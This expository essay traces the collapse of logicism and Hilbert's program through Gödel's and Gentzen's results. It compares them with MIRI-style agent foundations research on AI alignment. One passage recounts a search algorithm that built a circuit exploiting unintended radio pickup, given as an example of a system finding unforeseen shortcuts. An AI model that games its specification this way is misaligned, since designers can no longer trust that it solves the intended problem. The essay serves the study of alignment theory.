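# What collapsed foundational programs in mathematics suggest about agent foundations research

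## The two kinds of research being compared

Between about 1880 and 1930, some mathematicians and philosophers pursued foundational programs, which were attempts to derive or justify all or large parts of mathematics from a small, explicit base. The two best known are logicism, developed by Gottlob Frege and later by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and the program David Hilbert set out in the 1920s. Neither reached its goal, but both produced a good deal of modern logic and contributed to computer science.

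Agent foundations is a younger and much smaller field. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about how agents would ideally reason and make decisions, hoping these will help people design AI safely. Much of the early work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which has since closed its agent foundations team. Even if the field fell short of its aims, one can defend it by analogy with Hilbert, who also fell short of his, though few logicians wish he had never tried.

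### Formal systems

A formal system is a precise language with axioms (its starting statements) and rules of inference, in which a machine can check whether something is a proof. A very small one has a symbol 0, a symbol s for "the next number after", a plus sign, the usual rules for logic and equality, and two axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + s(y) = s(x + y)

In this notation 2 is ss0. The proof that 2 + 1 = 3 starts with ss0 + s0, uses the second axiom to turn it into s(ss0 + 0), and uses the first to turn that into sss0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logicism and Neologicism* (2013) proves 7 + 5 = 12 from the same axioms, with five uses of the second and one of the first. A program that could only match symbols could check the whole proof, because no step takes any insight into numbers.

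A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The addition system is consistent, because both its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and sound rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Adding the axioms "0 = s0" and "0 ≠ s0" would make it inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so its proofs are worthless as evidence for anything. This is because it proves both A and not-A for some statement A. From A it follows that "A or B", where B is any statement, and from "A or B" and not-A it follows that B.

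A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The addition system is not complete, because it cannot settle whether 0 = s0. The ordinary numbers satisfy both axioms, and there 0 = s0 is false. But a world with a single object also satisfies them, if the next thing after 0 is 0 again and 0 + 0 = 0, and there 0 = s0 is true. Anything the system proves must be true in both worlds, so it can prove neither 0 = s0 nor its negation. Better axioms can make a theory of addition complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, a 1929 theory of the natural numbers with addition and no multiplication.

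A system is decidable if some mechanical method can determine, in finitely many steps, whether the system proves any given statement. The logic of "and", "or" and "not" is decidable by truth tables. The statement "P or not P" contains one letter, so its table has two rows. It is true in both, so the logic proves it. "P" alone is false in one row and "not P" is false in the other, so the logic proves neither and is therefore incomplete, even though it is decidable.

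Checking a proof is much easier than finding out whether one exists. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two: a well-made system always has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof, but systems strong enough for arithmetic usually have none for whether a statement is provable. If a consistent system is complete, a machine can decide whether a statement is provable. It checks every finite string of symbols in turn until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation, one of which must exist. This method is hopelessly slow, but it shows why someone who hoped for complete axioms for mathematics would also hope for a mechanical way to answer every mathematical question.

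### What the mathematicians wanted

Logicism is the thesis that mathematics reduces to logic. Its defenders mostly meant arithmetic and the theory of the real numbers (Frege left out Euclidean geometry). They had to define the basic notions of arithmetic in purely logical terms and then derive its first principles as theorems of logic. In Frege's treatment of number, for example, "the number of apples in the basket is 2" is equivalent to "there is an apple in the basket, and another apple, and no others", which does not mention a number. Immanuel Kant had held that nobody could extract 12 from the concepts of 7 and 5 alone, and that arithmetic rests on our intuition of time. Frege wanted proofs without gaps, so that nobody could rely on intuition without noticing. If he succeeded, people could be as certain of arithmetic as they are of logic. A strong logicist holds that every truth of arithmetic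 is a truth of logic, while a weak one holds this only for theorems, a difference that matters once some truths turn out to be unprovable.

Frege's system allowed him to form a class from any concept. In a letter of June 16, 1902, Russell pointed out that this leads to a contradiction for the concept "is not a member of itself". The class of everything that falls under that concept is a member of itself if and only if it is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, the letter arrived while the second volume of Frege's main work was in press, and Frege hurriedly wrote an appendix about it. The paradox also affected mathematicians who reasoned about infinite sets, because they formed sets in much the same way, and a single contradiction is enough to prove everything. Hilbert (1926), in *On the infinite*, recalled that the paradox had a "downright catastrophic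 effect" and called the situation intolerable. He asked where certainty could come from if the methods that everyone learns and teaches in mathematics led to absurdities.

Russell answered with a theory of types, which restricts what a class may contain, and he and Whitehead rebuilt arithmetic on it in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13). Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908 that blocked the known paradoxes. But Hilbert demanded a demonstration that contradictions were "absolutely impossible", and Zermelo himself called a consistency proof "essential" for his axioms (both quoted in Glasman 2026, *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*).

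Hilbert's program was his plan for giving that demonstration. Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* explains that the 1921 proposal had two parts. Mathematicians should first formalize all of classical mathematics in axiomatic systems. They should then prove these systems consistent by "finitary" means, using only elementary reasoning about concrete signs that never treats an infinite collection as a finished whole. Hilbert's basic signs were rows of strokes. Placing 11 and 111 side by side gives the same row in either order, and in finitary terms 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means only that. A proof about infinite sets is a finite row of symbols, so the claim that no such row ends in a contradiction is a claim about finite objects. Even a critic like L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected much of the usual reasoning about infinity, might therefore have to accept a proof of it. Hilbert also believed, as he had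 announced in Paris in 1900, that mathematicians can answer every well-posed mathematical question, so his students in the 1920s worked on completeness and decidability as well as consistency. He described his goal as "to establish once and for all the certitude of mathematical methods".

### What agent foundations wanted

The founding document of MIRI's plan is Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argue that building one requires an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, a way to specify good goals, and an agent that helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the questions they thought researchers could already work on concerned reliability.

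Soares and Fallenstein's case for theory starts from a distrust of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search algorithm assigned to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have seen this in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its designers would find stranger shortcuts, with more at stake. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and exactly why a given practical system should be expected to solve it. Work on the second question had to wait until such systems existed, but they thought researchers could already start to state the problem.

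Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model for this. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that used a tree of possible moves and a procedure for working back through it. The full tree is far too large to build, but Soares and Fallenstein say it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without the idea of it. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, and they picked four topics.

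One was realistic world-models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had defined an idealized predictor that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and forecasts its next observation. This predictor is not part of the world it studies, but a real machine is, so the machine's hypotheses have to be worlds that contain it. There was no accepted way to define that set of worlds or to measure simplicity over it. Goals raise a further difficulty. Someone might ask an agent to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, when the agent's best model of physics has no atoms among its basic terms.

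Decisions also turned out to need a definition. To "take the action with the best consequences," a deterministic program has to evaluate what would happen if it took each available action, even though it will take exactly one. Suppose the program plays a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do) against an exact copy of itself. The standard causal method holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, but the copy will do whatever the program does. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for this link, and that still works when the opponent is a rewritten version of the program or matches it only 98% of the time.

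Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that follow from what a reasoner knows but that the reasoner has not had the means to work out. One illustration is a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner might have the complete plans and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory assumes that whoever knows the plans knows all their consequences, so it cannot represent this uncertainty.

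The last topic was trust in successor agents, called "Vingean reflection" after the writer Vernor Vinge. An AI system may design a smarter successor, but it cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than the original. The original system has to trust its successor on general grounds, and the natural grounds ("it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound") involve the same kind of self-reference that caused trouble in mathematics.

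Soares and Fallenstein worried that superintelligence might well be reached without this theory, using poorly understood methods. Their argument depends on the further claim that a system built that way probably could not be aligned. They support this judgment with examples but do not prove it. They also conceded that progress on their topics might make it easier to build intelligent systems in general, though they expected it to help more with aligned ones.

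### The argument under test

The defense of agent foundations by analogy with mathematics has four premises:

1. The mathematical programs failed at their stated goals.
2. They still produced great value.
3. Agent foundations resembles them in the features that produced that value.
4. Such value would arrive in time and serve the safety of AI.

If all four premises hold, there is reason to expect agent foundations to produce something useful even if nobody ever reaches its main goals. The premises about mathematics have the most support. Zach writes that Hilbert's project was unsuccessful but had an enormous impact on logic. Chaitin, in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, says the attempt to formalize all mathematical reasoning was in one way "a spectacular failure", but he calls formalism for computing the biggest success of the century. He also suggests that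 people invented the computer to help clarify a question about the foundations of mathematics, though he warns that he is exaggerating. Premise 2 does not need a claim that strong.

The resemblance in premise 3 is harder to establish, since someone has to say which features of the older programs were responsible for their outcomes. One obvious difference is that Frege and Hilbert were trying to secure a subject that people had practiced for centuries, and they knew correct arithmetic when they saw it. A practitioner writes in the essay *Agent foundations* that researchers in the field study a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely with mathematics, and are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Premise 4 has no counterpart in the history, because Hilbert had no deadline. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein could still describe superintelligent systems as "firmly in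 the domain of futurism", and a theory that took decades to produce results might have seemed soon enough.

"Value" also covers several things in this argument. Partial value is success at a weaker or restricted version of the stated goal. For example, Presburger arithmetic is complete and decidable, but it covers only addition. Byproduct value is a useful result that arose from pursuing the goal but was not the goal itself, such as the early versions of programming languages that Chaitin finds in the logicians' work. A limit result is a theorem showing that a goal cannot be reached as stated, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

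A program may yield one of these without the others. By 2014 agent foundations had a small limit result without a matching success. Soares and Fallenstein report that one group had defined a desirable way of assigning starting probabilities to logical sentences, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then proved that no computable procedure can even approximate it. The distinction matters most for premise 4. A limit result can help safety by keeping designers from pursuing an impossible guarantee. A byproduct may be valuable but do nothing for safety, or even speed up the building of systems that nobody yet knows how to align.

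## How the programs in mathematics collapsed

The foundational programs collapsed in different ways. Russell derived a contradiction from Frege's axioms. Nobody has found a contradiction in *Principia Mathematica*, but it needed axioms that most philosophers did not accept as logic. A later theorem implies, on one widely accepted assumption, that Hilbert's plan cannot achieve its goal.

### Frege's contradiction

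Frege's theory of classes depended on an axiom he called Basic Law V. For any concepts F and G, it states:

- The class of Fs is the same as the class of Gs if and only if exactly the same things are F and G.

This looks harmless. But Frege's system also supplied a class for every concept, and it let him form a concept from any condition he could write down. Together these assumptions produce Russell's paradox:

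1. Call something an R if it is the class of some concept that it does not itself fall under. The class of cats is not a cat, so it is an R.
2. R is a concept, so there is a class of Rs. Call this class r.
3. Suppose r is an R. Then r is the class of some concept F, and r is not an F. But r is also the class of Rs, so F and R have the same class. By Basic Law V, the same things are F and R. Since r is not an F, r is not an R, which contradicts the supposition.
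4. So r is not an R. But then r is the class of a concept, namely R, that it does not fall under. By the definition in step 1, r is an R.

The argument uses Basic Law V only in step 3, and only to infer "same members" from "same class". Because of this contradiction, Frege's system could prove both 7 + 5 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 13, so his derivation was no longer evidence for arithmetic. The thesis that mathematics is logic could still be true, but its defenders had to give up Basic Law V, or the rule that every concept has a class, or the freedom to form concepts from any condition.

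### What *Principia Mathematica* had to assume

Russell and Whitehead gave up the freedom to form concepts. They sorted everything into types, with individuals at the bottom, then properties of individuals, then properties of those properties. A property can apply only to things of a lower type, so "is not a member of itself" is not a meaningful condition, and nobody can write down step 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* (1996) explains that these simple types are enough to block the paradoxes about classes. Russell and Whitehead also wanted to block paradoxes like that of Epimenides, who asserts only that everything he asserts is false. They split each type into orders, so that a statement about all statements of one order belongs to the next order up.

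The theory of types made it hard to prove that there are infinitely many numbers. Frege could prove it by counting the numbers themselves, since the collection of 0 and 1 has two members, the collection of 0, 1 and 2 has three, and so on. In a theory of types, numbers built this way would each have a different type, and no class could contain them all. *Principia* instead defines a number as the class of all classes of a given size, so 2 is the class of all pairs. But if the world contained only five individuals, there would be no class of six individuals, so 6 would be the empty class. 7 would be empty too, and 6 would equal 7. To prevent this, Russell and Whitehead assumed an axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many individuals. That seems to be a claim about the world, and it is hard to see why logic alone should guarantee it.

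Orders caused a problem for the real numbers. Mathematicians constantly use the least upper bound of a set of numbers, which is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. Its definition refers to the whole set, so it belongs to a higher order than the numbers in the set and can't be counted among them. The axiom of reducibility, which the historian Akihiro Kanamori called the work of "an artful dodger", avoids this problem by stating that for every property, however complicated its definition, some property of the lowest order applies to exactly the same things. This preserves ordinary analysis but cancels much of the effect of having orders.

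Russell tried to do without the axiom of reducibility. In a 1925 appendix to the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*, he offered a proof of mathematical induction that did not use it. In 1944 Gödel pointed out an elementary mistake in the proof, and in 1974 John Myhill showed that no such proof is possible in a system that has orders but lacks the axiom.

In their defense, Russell and Whitehead wrote that the reason for accepting any axiom is "always largely inductive", meaning that many nearly certain things follow from it and nothing probably false does. This is a sensible view of axioms, but it gives up much of what made logicism attractive. Frege had hoped that people would trust arithmetic because it follows from logic, but this defense reverses that by justifying the axioms through the arithmetic that follows from them.

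Zach reports that in 1917 Hilbert thought Russell and Whitehead's *Principia* had essentially solved the problem of consistency for arithmetic. By about 1920 he had changed his mind, mainly because he could not accept reducibility as a logical axiom. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the extra axioms in 1922, and many philosophers followed him. These objections did not refute logicism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers still think a modified version could work.

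### The first incompleteness theorem

By 1928 Hilbert believed that his program had nearly succeeded for arithmetic. His school replaced every claim of the form "some number has property A" with a claim about a term that stands for such a number. Given a proof, they would set all these terms to 0 and calculate. If a line came out false, they would use the failure to find a better value and try again. If this process always stops, every line of every proof turns into a true statement about particular numbers, and no proof can end in 0 = 1. Wilhelm Ackermann had worked out a version that his colleagues believed was correct. Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that only an elementary theorem about finiteness was missing.

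*The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (Kripke, 2021) suggests that Hilbert's school was so sure because its members tacitly assumed the axioms of arithmetic were true, although officially they did not appeal to this. If the axioms are true, the right values exist, and finding them takes only ingenuity.

Kurt Gödel set out to advance Hilbert's program. Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'* that Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of analysis from arithmetic, and needed to define truth for arithmetical sentences within arithmetic. He found that he could define provability but not truth, so the two had to be different. A system that proves only truths must therefore leave some truths unproved. Gödel announced his result in Königsberg in September 1930. According to Glasman, Hilbert said "We must know. We shall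 know" in a speech in the same city the next day.

The proof begins by turning statements about formulas into statements about numbers. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, Gödel gave each basic sign a number: 1 for "0", 3 for "S" (the successor sign), 5 for "not", and so on. To code a string of signs, he used their numbers, in order, as exponents on successive primes, starting with 2. The string S0, which stands for the number one, has signs numbered 3 and 1, so its code is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factoring 24 gives the string back. A proof is a series of formulas, so it gets a code in the same way.

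"x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is now a relation between two numbers that one can check by calculation. Any system with enough basic arithmetic proves every true instance of such a relation and disproves every false one.

Gödel then built a sentence about its own provability. List all the formulas that have one gap for a number, and consider this one:

- The result of putting n into the gap of formula n is not provable.

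Here n marks the gap. This is itself a formula with one gap, so it is somewhere on the list, say at place q. Putting q into its gap gives a sentence G:

- The result of putting q into the gap of formula q is not provable.

But putting q into the gap of formula q gives G, so G is true if and only if G is not provable. Gödel noted that this is not circular, because G describes a definite formula by its place on a list, and that formula turns out to be G.

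Suppose the system proves G. Then some number k codes the proof. The statement "k codes a proof of G" is true and checkable, so the system proves it. But G is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G", so the system also proves that k does not code one, which is a contradiction. Therefore, if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

To show that the system does not prove the negation of G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, namely that the system never proves "some number lacks property A" while also proving that 0 has A, that 1 has A, and so on for each number. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser proved incompleteness assuming only consistency.

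Adding G as a new axiom does not help, because the larger system has its own unprovable truth. The theorem applies to *Principia*, the usual axioms of set theory, and every consistent extension of them whose axioms a machine can recognize. It ended the hope for complete axioms. It also meant that strong logicists could no longer equate the truths of logic with the theorems of *Principia* or any similar system. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing ended the related hope for a mechanical decision method.

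### The second theorem and Hilbert's proof

Let Con be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which expresses the system's consistency in arithmetic. The argument that a consistent system does not prove G uses only elementary facts about numbers, so the system can carry it out. The rest is short:

1. The system proves "if Con, then G".
2. If it also proved Con, it would prove G.
3. If it is consistent, it does not prove G.
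4. So if it is consistent, it does not prove Con.

John von Neumann was in the audience in Königsberg and worked this out on his own. He wrote to Gödel, who already had it. (It is also a special case of Löb's theorem, from 1955.)

Hilbert wanted to prove the system consistent by much weaker, finitary means. A proof from the system itself would not have satisfied him, since an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency. But if the system contains those finitary means, any finitary proof of its consistency could be carried out inside it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such proof exists if the system is consistent.

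The argument therefore depends on whether finitary reasoning fits inside the system. Gödel's 1931 paper left open the possibility that some finitary methods do not. In January 1931 Paul Bernays, Hilbert's main collaborator, wrote to Gödel that von Neumann considered the matter certain, while he and Gödel considered it unsettled. In the preface to the 1934 textbook he published with Bernays, Hilbert denied that Gödel had refuted the program. According to *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he wrote that the result showed only the need to "exploit the finitary standpoint in a sharper way". Bernays's own preface to the same volume is less confident, and Wirth (2018), in *A Most Interesting Draft for Hilbert and Bernays' "Grundlagen der Mathematik"*, notes that it mentions a nearly finished draft they had to withdraw because Jacques Herbrand and Gödel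 had completely changed the field.

Gödel's caveat was logically correct, but nobody has given a convincing example of a finitary method that his theorem doesn't cover. Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly, and later philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Charles Parsons would not even admit exponentiation. William Tait admits everything in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system for functions defined step by step from earlier values. Georg Kreisel admits more. But Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for addition and multiplication with mathematical induction, includes all the methods they allow. Zach writes that since about 1934 nearly everyone has agreed that it also includes every method Hilbert's school had accepted as finitary before Gödel.

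In 1931 Hilbert proposed a rule that might have escaped Gödel's theorems. It allows anyone who has shown by finitary means that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is correct to take "every number has A" as an axiom. A machine can't recognize which axioms this allows, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to the resulting system. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen defended Hilbert along these lines in 1979, but Aleksandar Ignjatović later raised serious doubts about whether a finitist could accept Detlefsen's version of the rule.

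Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for arithmetic also used a principle that arithmetic cannot prove, and whether that principle counts as finitary is disputed.

### Other defenses of Hilbert

One of Detlefsen's two further arguments is that Hilbert only needed to justify the part of infinitary mathematics that is useful as a tool. That excludes proofs too long for any human to follow and proofs more complicated than a finitary proof of the same result. What remains may be too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply. This argument might be right, but it defends a smaller goal than Hilbert's announced goal of securing all of classical mathematics.

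His other argument is that Con is only one way to express consistency. Suppose a derivation of A counts as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code ends in "not A". Peano arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense. The argument takes an ordinary proof of 0 ≠ 1 and checks that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a derivation of 0 = 1. But this check could succeed even if the system were inconsistent, because a derivation of 0 = 1 might have a larger code. So the new sentence is provable, but it does not give the assurance that Hilbert wanted. Zach doubts that Hilbert would have accepted such a notion of proof.

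Some logicians think Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is enough to defeat Hilbert's program without the second. *From foundations to applications* (2026) traces a shift in Hilbert's aims in the later 1920s, from consistency towards "conservativity", the requirement that any finitary statement provable with infinitary mathematics also be provable without it. A system S for finitary mathematics does not prove its own Gödel sentence G. But a larger system T for all of mathematics can prove that S is consistent, and therefore proves G. Since G is a general statement about numbers of the kind a finitist understands, T is not conservative. Detlefsen answers that Hilbert only needed T never to contradict finitary mathematics. Zach agrees that Hilbert never clearly stated conservativity for general statements as a goal, so the argument from the second theorem is safer.

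The most recent challenge is Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026). Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are also true in structures that contain extra, "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an extra number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" without coding an actual proof. Artemov therefore treats consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. He gives a procedure that produces a Peano arithmetic proof of each statement in the series, and Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always works.

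Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends this to set theory, but also shows that such a procedure is easy to get. Given n, the procedure checks whether n codes a contradiction. If it doesn't, the procedure turns the check into a proof that it doesn't. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove the same statement, since anything follows from a contradiction. This works even for an inconsistent system. Artemov's proof also gives a reason why each derivation can't end in 0 = 1. It defines truth for formulas as complex as those in the derivation and shows that every line is true. That reasoning needs the full strength of Peano arithmetic, including induction on statements about all numbers. It is an interesting result about what "consistency" means, but someone who doubted Peano arithmetic would have to trust it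 before the proof could reassure them, which is the problem Hilbert was trying to avoid.

### Kripke's route

Kripke argues that Hilbert's school could almost have discovered the problem from its own method, which was to replace terms with numbers. The method would have established more than consistency. Suppose a system proves "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where A can be checked by calculation. The method was supposed to show that, for any given x, the system also proves A(x, y) for some particular y. This claim about the system applies to itself because it has the same form: for every such proof and every x, there is a proof of a particular case.

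Assume the system proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this check", and suppose it proves the claim. Applying the claim to its own proof shows that the system proves a particular case of it. That case names a number, and the number must code a proof of a particular case. In any standard coding, a proof has a larger code than any number written out in it. So the second proof has a smaller code than the first, and it names a number that codes a still smaller proof, and so on. Since whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever, the system does not prove the claim.

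Kripke calls Gödel's argument a "deus ex machina" because it brought in a specially built sentence that had nothing to do with Hilbert's methods. Kripke's argument needs no such sentence, but it does need Gödel's coding. It also relies on the disputed condition, since he assumes throughout that the program's results can be formalized in the system they are about. So it is not independent evidence that finitary reasoning fits inside the system. But it makes the failure look less like bad luck, because the general guarantee about proofs that Hilbert's school wanted also had to cover itself.

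### Three kinds of failure

A contradiction, like Russell's, is the most sudden way for a formal system to fail, because every theorem loses its support at once. It is also fairly easy to learn from, because the four-step derivation of the paradox shows which assumptions conflict, and people can drop one and see how much of the system survives. The contradiction refutes a set of axioms, but the goal behind them may still be achievable.

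A proof that the goal is impossible rules out future attempts as well as past ones. If finitary reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, then no improved version of Ackermann's proof could have worked, and choosing other consistent axioms that contain Peano arithmetic would not have helped. But such a proof applies only to the goal as stated, so people could argue for decades about what "finitary" meant, and it matters whether Hilbert wanted consistency or something stronger.

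*Principia* lost support without anyone refuting it. Critics judged that its axioms were not logic, other logicians wrote clearer systems, and by the 1950s nobody used it as a textbook. This kind of failure is a matter of judgment, and a better argument could reverse it. A program also doesn't always lose support when its justification fails. Hilbert's school never produced the consistency proof that Zermelo had wanted for set theory, yet mathematicians kept set theory. Glasman thinks this was partly a social victory, since Hilbert had already pushed Brouwer off the board of Germany's leading mathematical journal.

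Gödel's theorems are limit results, and they were useful well before anyone built on them. In January 1931 Bernays and von Neumann could infer from them that Ackermann's consistency proof contained an error, before they knew where it was. Von Neumann soon found a counterexample to the method. Without Gödel's theorems, people might have relied on that proof for years. The theorems also state their own conditions, so logicians can look for ways around them, such as a weaker system, a stronger method of proof, or a more modest goal. And because a consistent system that meets these conditions cannot prove the sentence stating its own consistency, logicians can use such sentences to compare the strength of different systems.

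A proof that something is impossible can also do harm if people forget its conditions. Artemov compares the reception of Gödel's theorem with that of a theorem von Neumann published in 1932. Von Neumann's theorem seemed to rule out "hidden variables", unobserved properties that would determine the outcomes of quantum measurements in advance. By the usual account, it led physicists to stop looking for such variables until John Bell exposed an unjustified assumption in the proof in 1966. The mathematician Grete Hermann had noticed the problem earlier.

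## What was saved of the original goals

After 1931, some logicians kept Hilbert's finitary standard but applied it to less of mathematics. Others kept all of arithmetic but allowed stronger methods. Philosophers later did something similar for logicism by adding one principle to logic and deriving arithmetic from both.

Hilbert's standard turned out to be attainable for some smaller systems. According to Zach, von Neumann gave a sound consistency proof in 1925 for a system without mathematical induction. In an online discussion, *Hilbert's program and RCF*, the logician Harvey Friedman points out that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the weak system that Tait identified with finitary reasoning, proves the consistency of elementary algebra and geometry. This theory of algebra and geometry covers addition, multiplication and order for the real numbers, but it cannot single out the whole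 numbers, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to it.

### Relative consistency

A relative consistency proof shows that if one system is consistent, so is another. In 1932–33 Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently proved Peano arithmetic consistent relative to intuitionistic arithmetic, which has the same axioms about numbers but does not assume that every statement is either true or false. They rewrote "A or B" as "not both not-A and not-B", and "some number has A" as "not every number lacks A". Every theorem of Peano arithmetic then becomes a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic. Since 0 = 1 is unchanged by the rewriting, a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would give one in intuitionistic arithmetic too.

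This result was a good answer to Brouwer, whose followers used intuitionistic logic, but it served Hilbert's aims less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory* explains that Hilbert had thought the danger lay in indirect proofs that something exists, which intuitionistic arithmetic avoids. The result meant that even intuitionistic arithmetic went beyond finitary reasoning. Gentzen wrote in February 1933 that "this original aim of Hilbert has not been achieved", but he still hoped to find a proof that started from something more evident.

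### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen published such a proof for all of Peano arithmetic in 1936. Like the method of Hilbert's school, it takes a supposed derivation of a contradiction and transforms it step by step. Each step is finitary, but the proof must also show that the steps come to an end. Zach (2026) argues in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* that showing this reintroduces the infinite.

The usual way to show that a process ends is to give each stage a weight that every step lowers. If the weights are whole numbers, the process has to stop, because a countdown from n has at most n steps. Pairs of whole numbers also work if the first number decides which pair is larger and the second only breaks ties. A step can go from (2, 1) down to (1, 1,000,000), but then the second number can fall at most a million times before the first has to fall again.

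Gentzen needed much longer countdowns. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) describes Gentzen's weights using only brackets. A weight is a finite list of weights, with no entry larger than the one before it. The smaller of two lists is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. If one list runs out before they differ, it is the smaller one.

- [] is 0,  is 1, [[], []] is 2, and so on.
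- ] is larger than all of these, because its first entry is  and theirs is []. Its usual name is ω.
- , []] is ω + 1.
- [[[], []]] is ω².

These lists represent ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal too large for any such list is ε₀ ("epsilon nought"), the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

Gentzen assigned every derivation in Peano arithmetic an ordinal below ε₀. He then described a step that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. A single contradiction would therefore produce an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. His one assumption beyond finitary reasoning is that no such sequence exists. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) states this more exactly as the assumption that no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever. Chow reports that the rest of the proof can be carried out in PRA.

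There is an argument for the assumption. In any sequence of these lists that never goes up, the first entries never go up either. They are less deeply nested than the lists, so by an earlier case of the same argument they eventually stop changing. After that, the number of copies of this entry at the front can only fall, so it settles too. The next entry then settles in the same way, and so on. Each new settled entry is smaller than the last, and all of them are less deeply nested than the lists, so there can be only finitely many. Once they have all settled, the whole list has stopped changing.

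The weakness is in "eventually", since there is no general way to calculate when the sequence settles. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument for any fixed depth of nesting, but not for all depths at once, because it would then prove its own consistency.

*Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a joke that Gentzen is the man who proved the consistency of arithmetic, which is induction up to ω, by means of induction up to ε₀. Tarski supposedly joked that the proof had raised his confidence in arithmetic by an epsilon, mathematicians' symbol for a tiny amount. The philosopher Crispin Wright made the objection seriously, arguing that nobody can understand the ordinals up to ε₀ without already trusting the idea of a whole number.

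Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent is not circular, for a reason that Kreisel pointed out. Peano arithmetic allows induction on any statement in its language, including ones like "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", which no calculation can check. Gentzen's induction goes further up the ordinals, but he uses it only for statements without "every" or "some". So primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) with his assumption proves some statements that Peano arithmetic cannot, and Peano arithmetic proves others that it cannot.

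It is harder to show that Gentzen's proof should reassure anyone. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* accepts Kreisel's point but finds ordinary induction more intuitive than induction up to ε₀, which seems right. Gentzen called his method "indisputable". The Bourbaki group of mathematicians, quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021), called the certainty of such reasoning "essentially a matter of personal psychology".

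In a 2010 lecture, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said that he did not find the proof convincing and seriously suspected that Peano arithmetic might be inconsistent. Chow answers that anyone who rejects this kind of induction must also doubt many routine arguments elsewhere in mathematics. This is a good reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it makes arithmetic only about as secure as the rest of mathematics, and Hilbert wanted to start from something more secure.

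Gentzen's method also gave logicians a way to measure the strength of formal systems. He showed in 1943 that Peano arithmetic proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Others have since found the corresponding ordinals for much stronger systems. But the philosopher Solomon Feferman complained that as the ordinals get more complicated, consistency proofs that use them mean less to anyone outside the field.

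### How much mathematics is finitary after all

Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, accepts that finitary reasoning is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) and asks how much of infinitary mathematics reduces to it.

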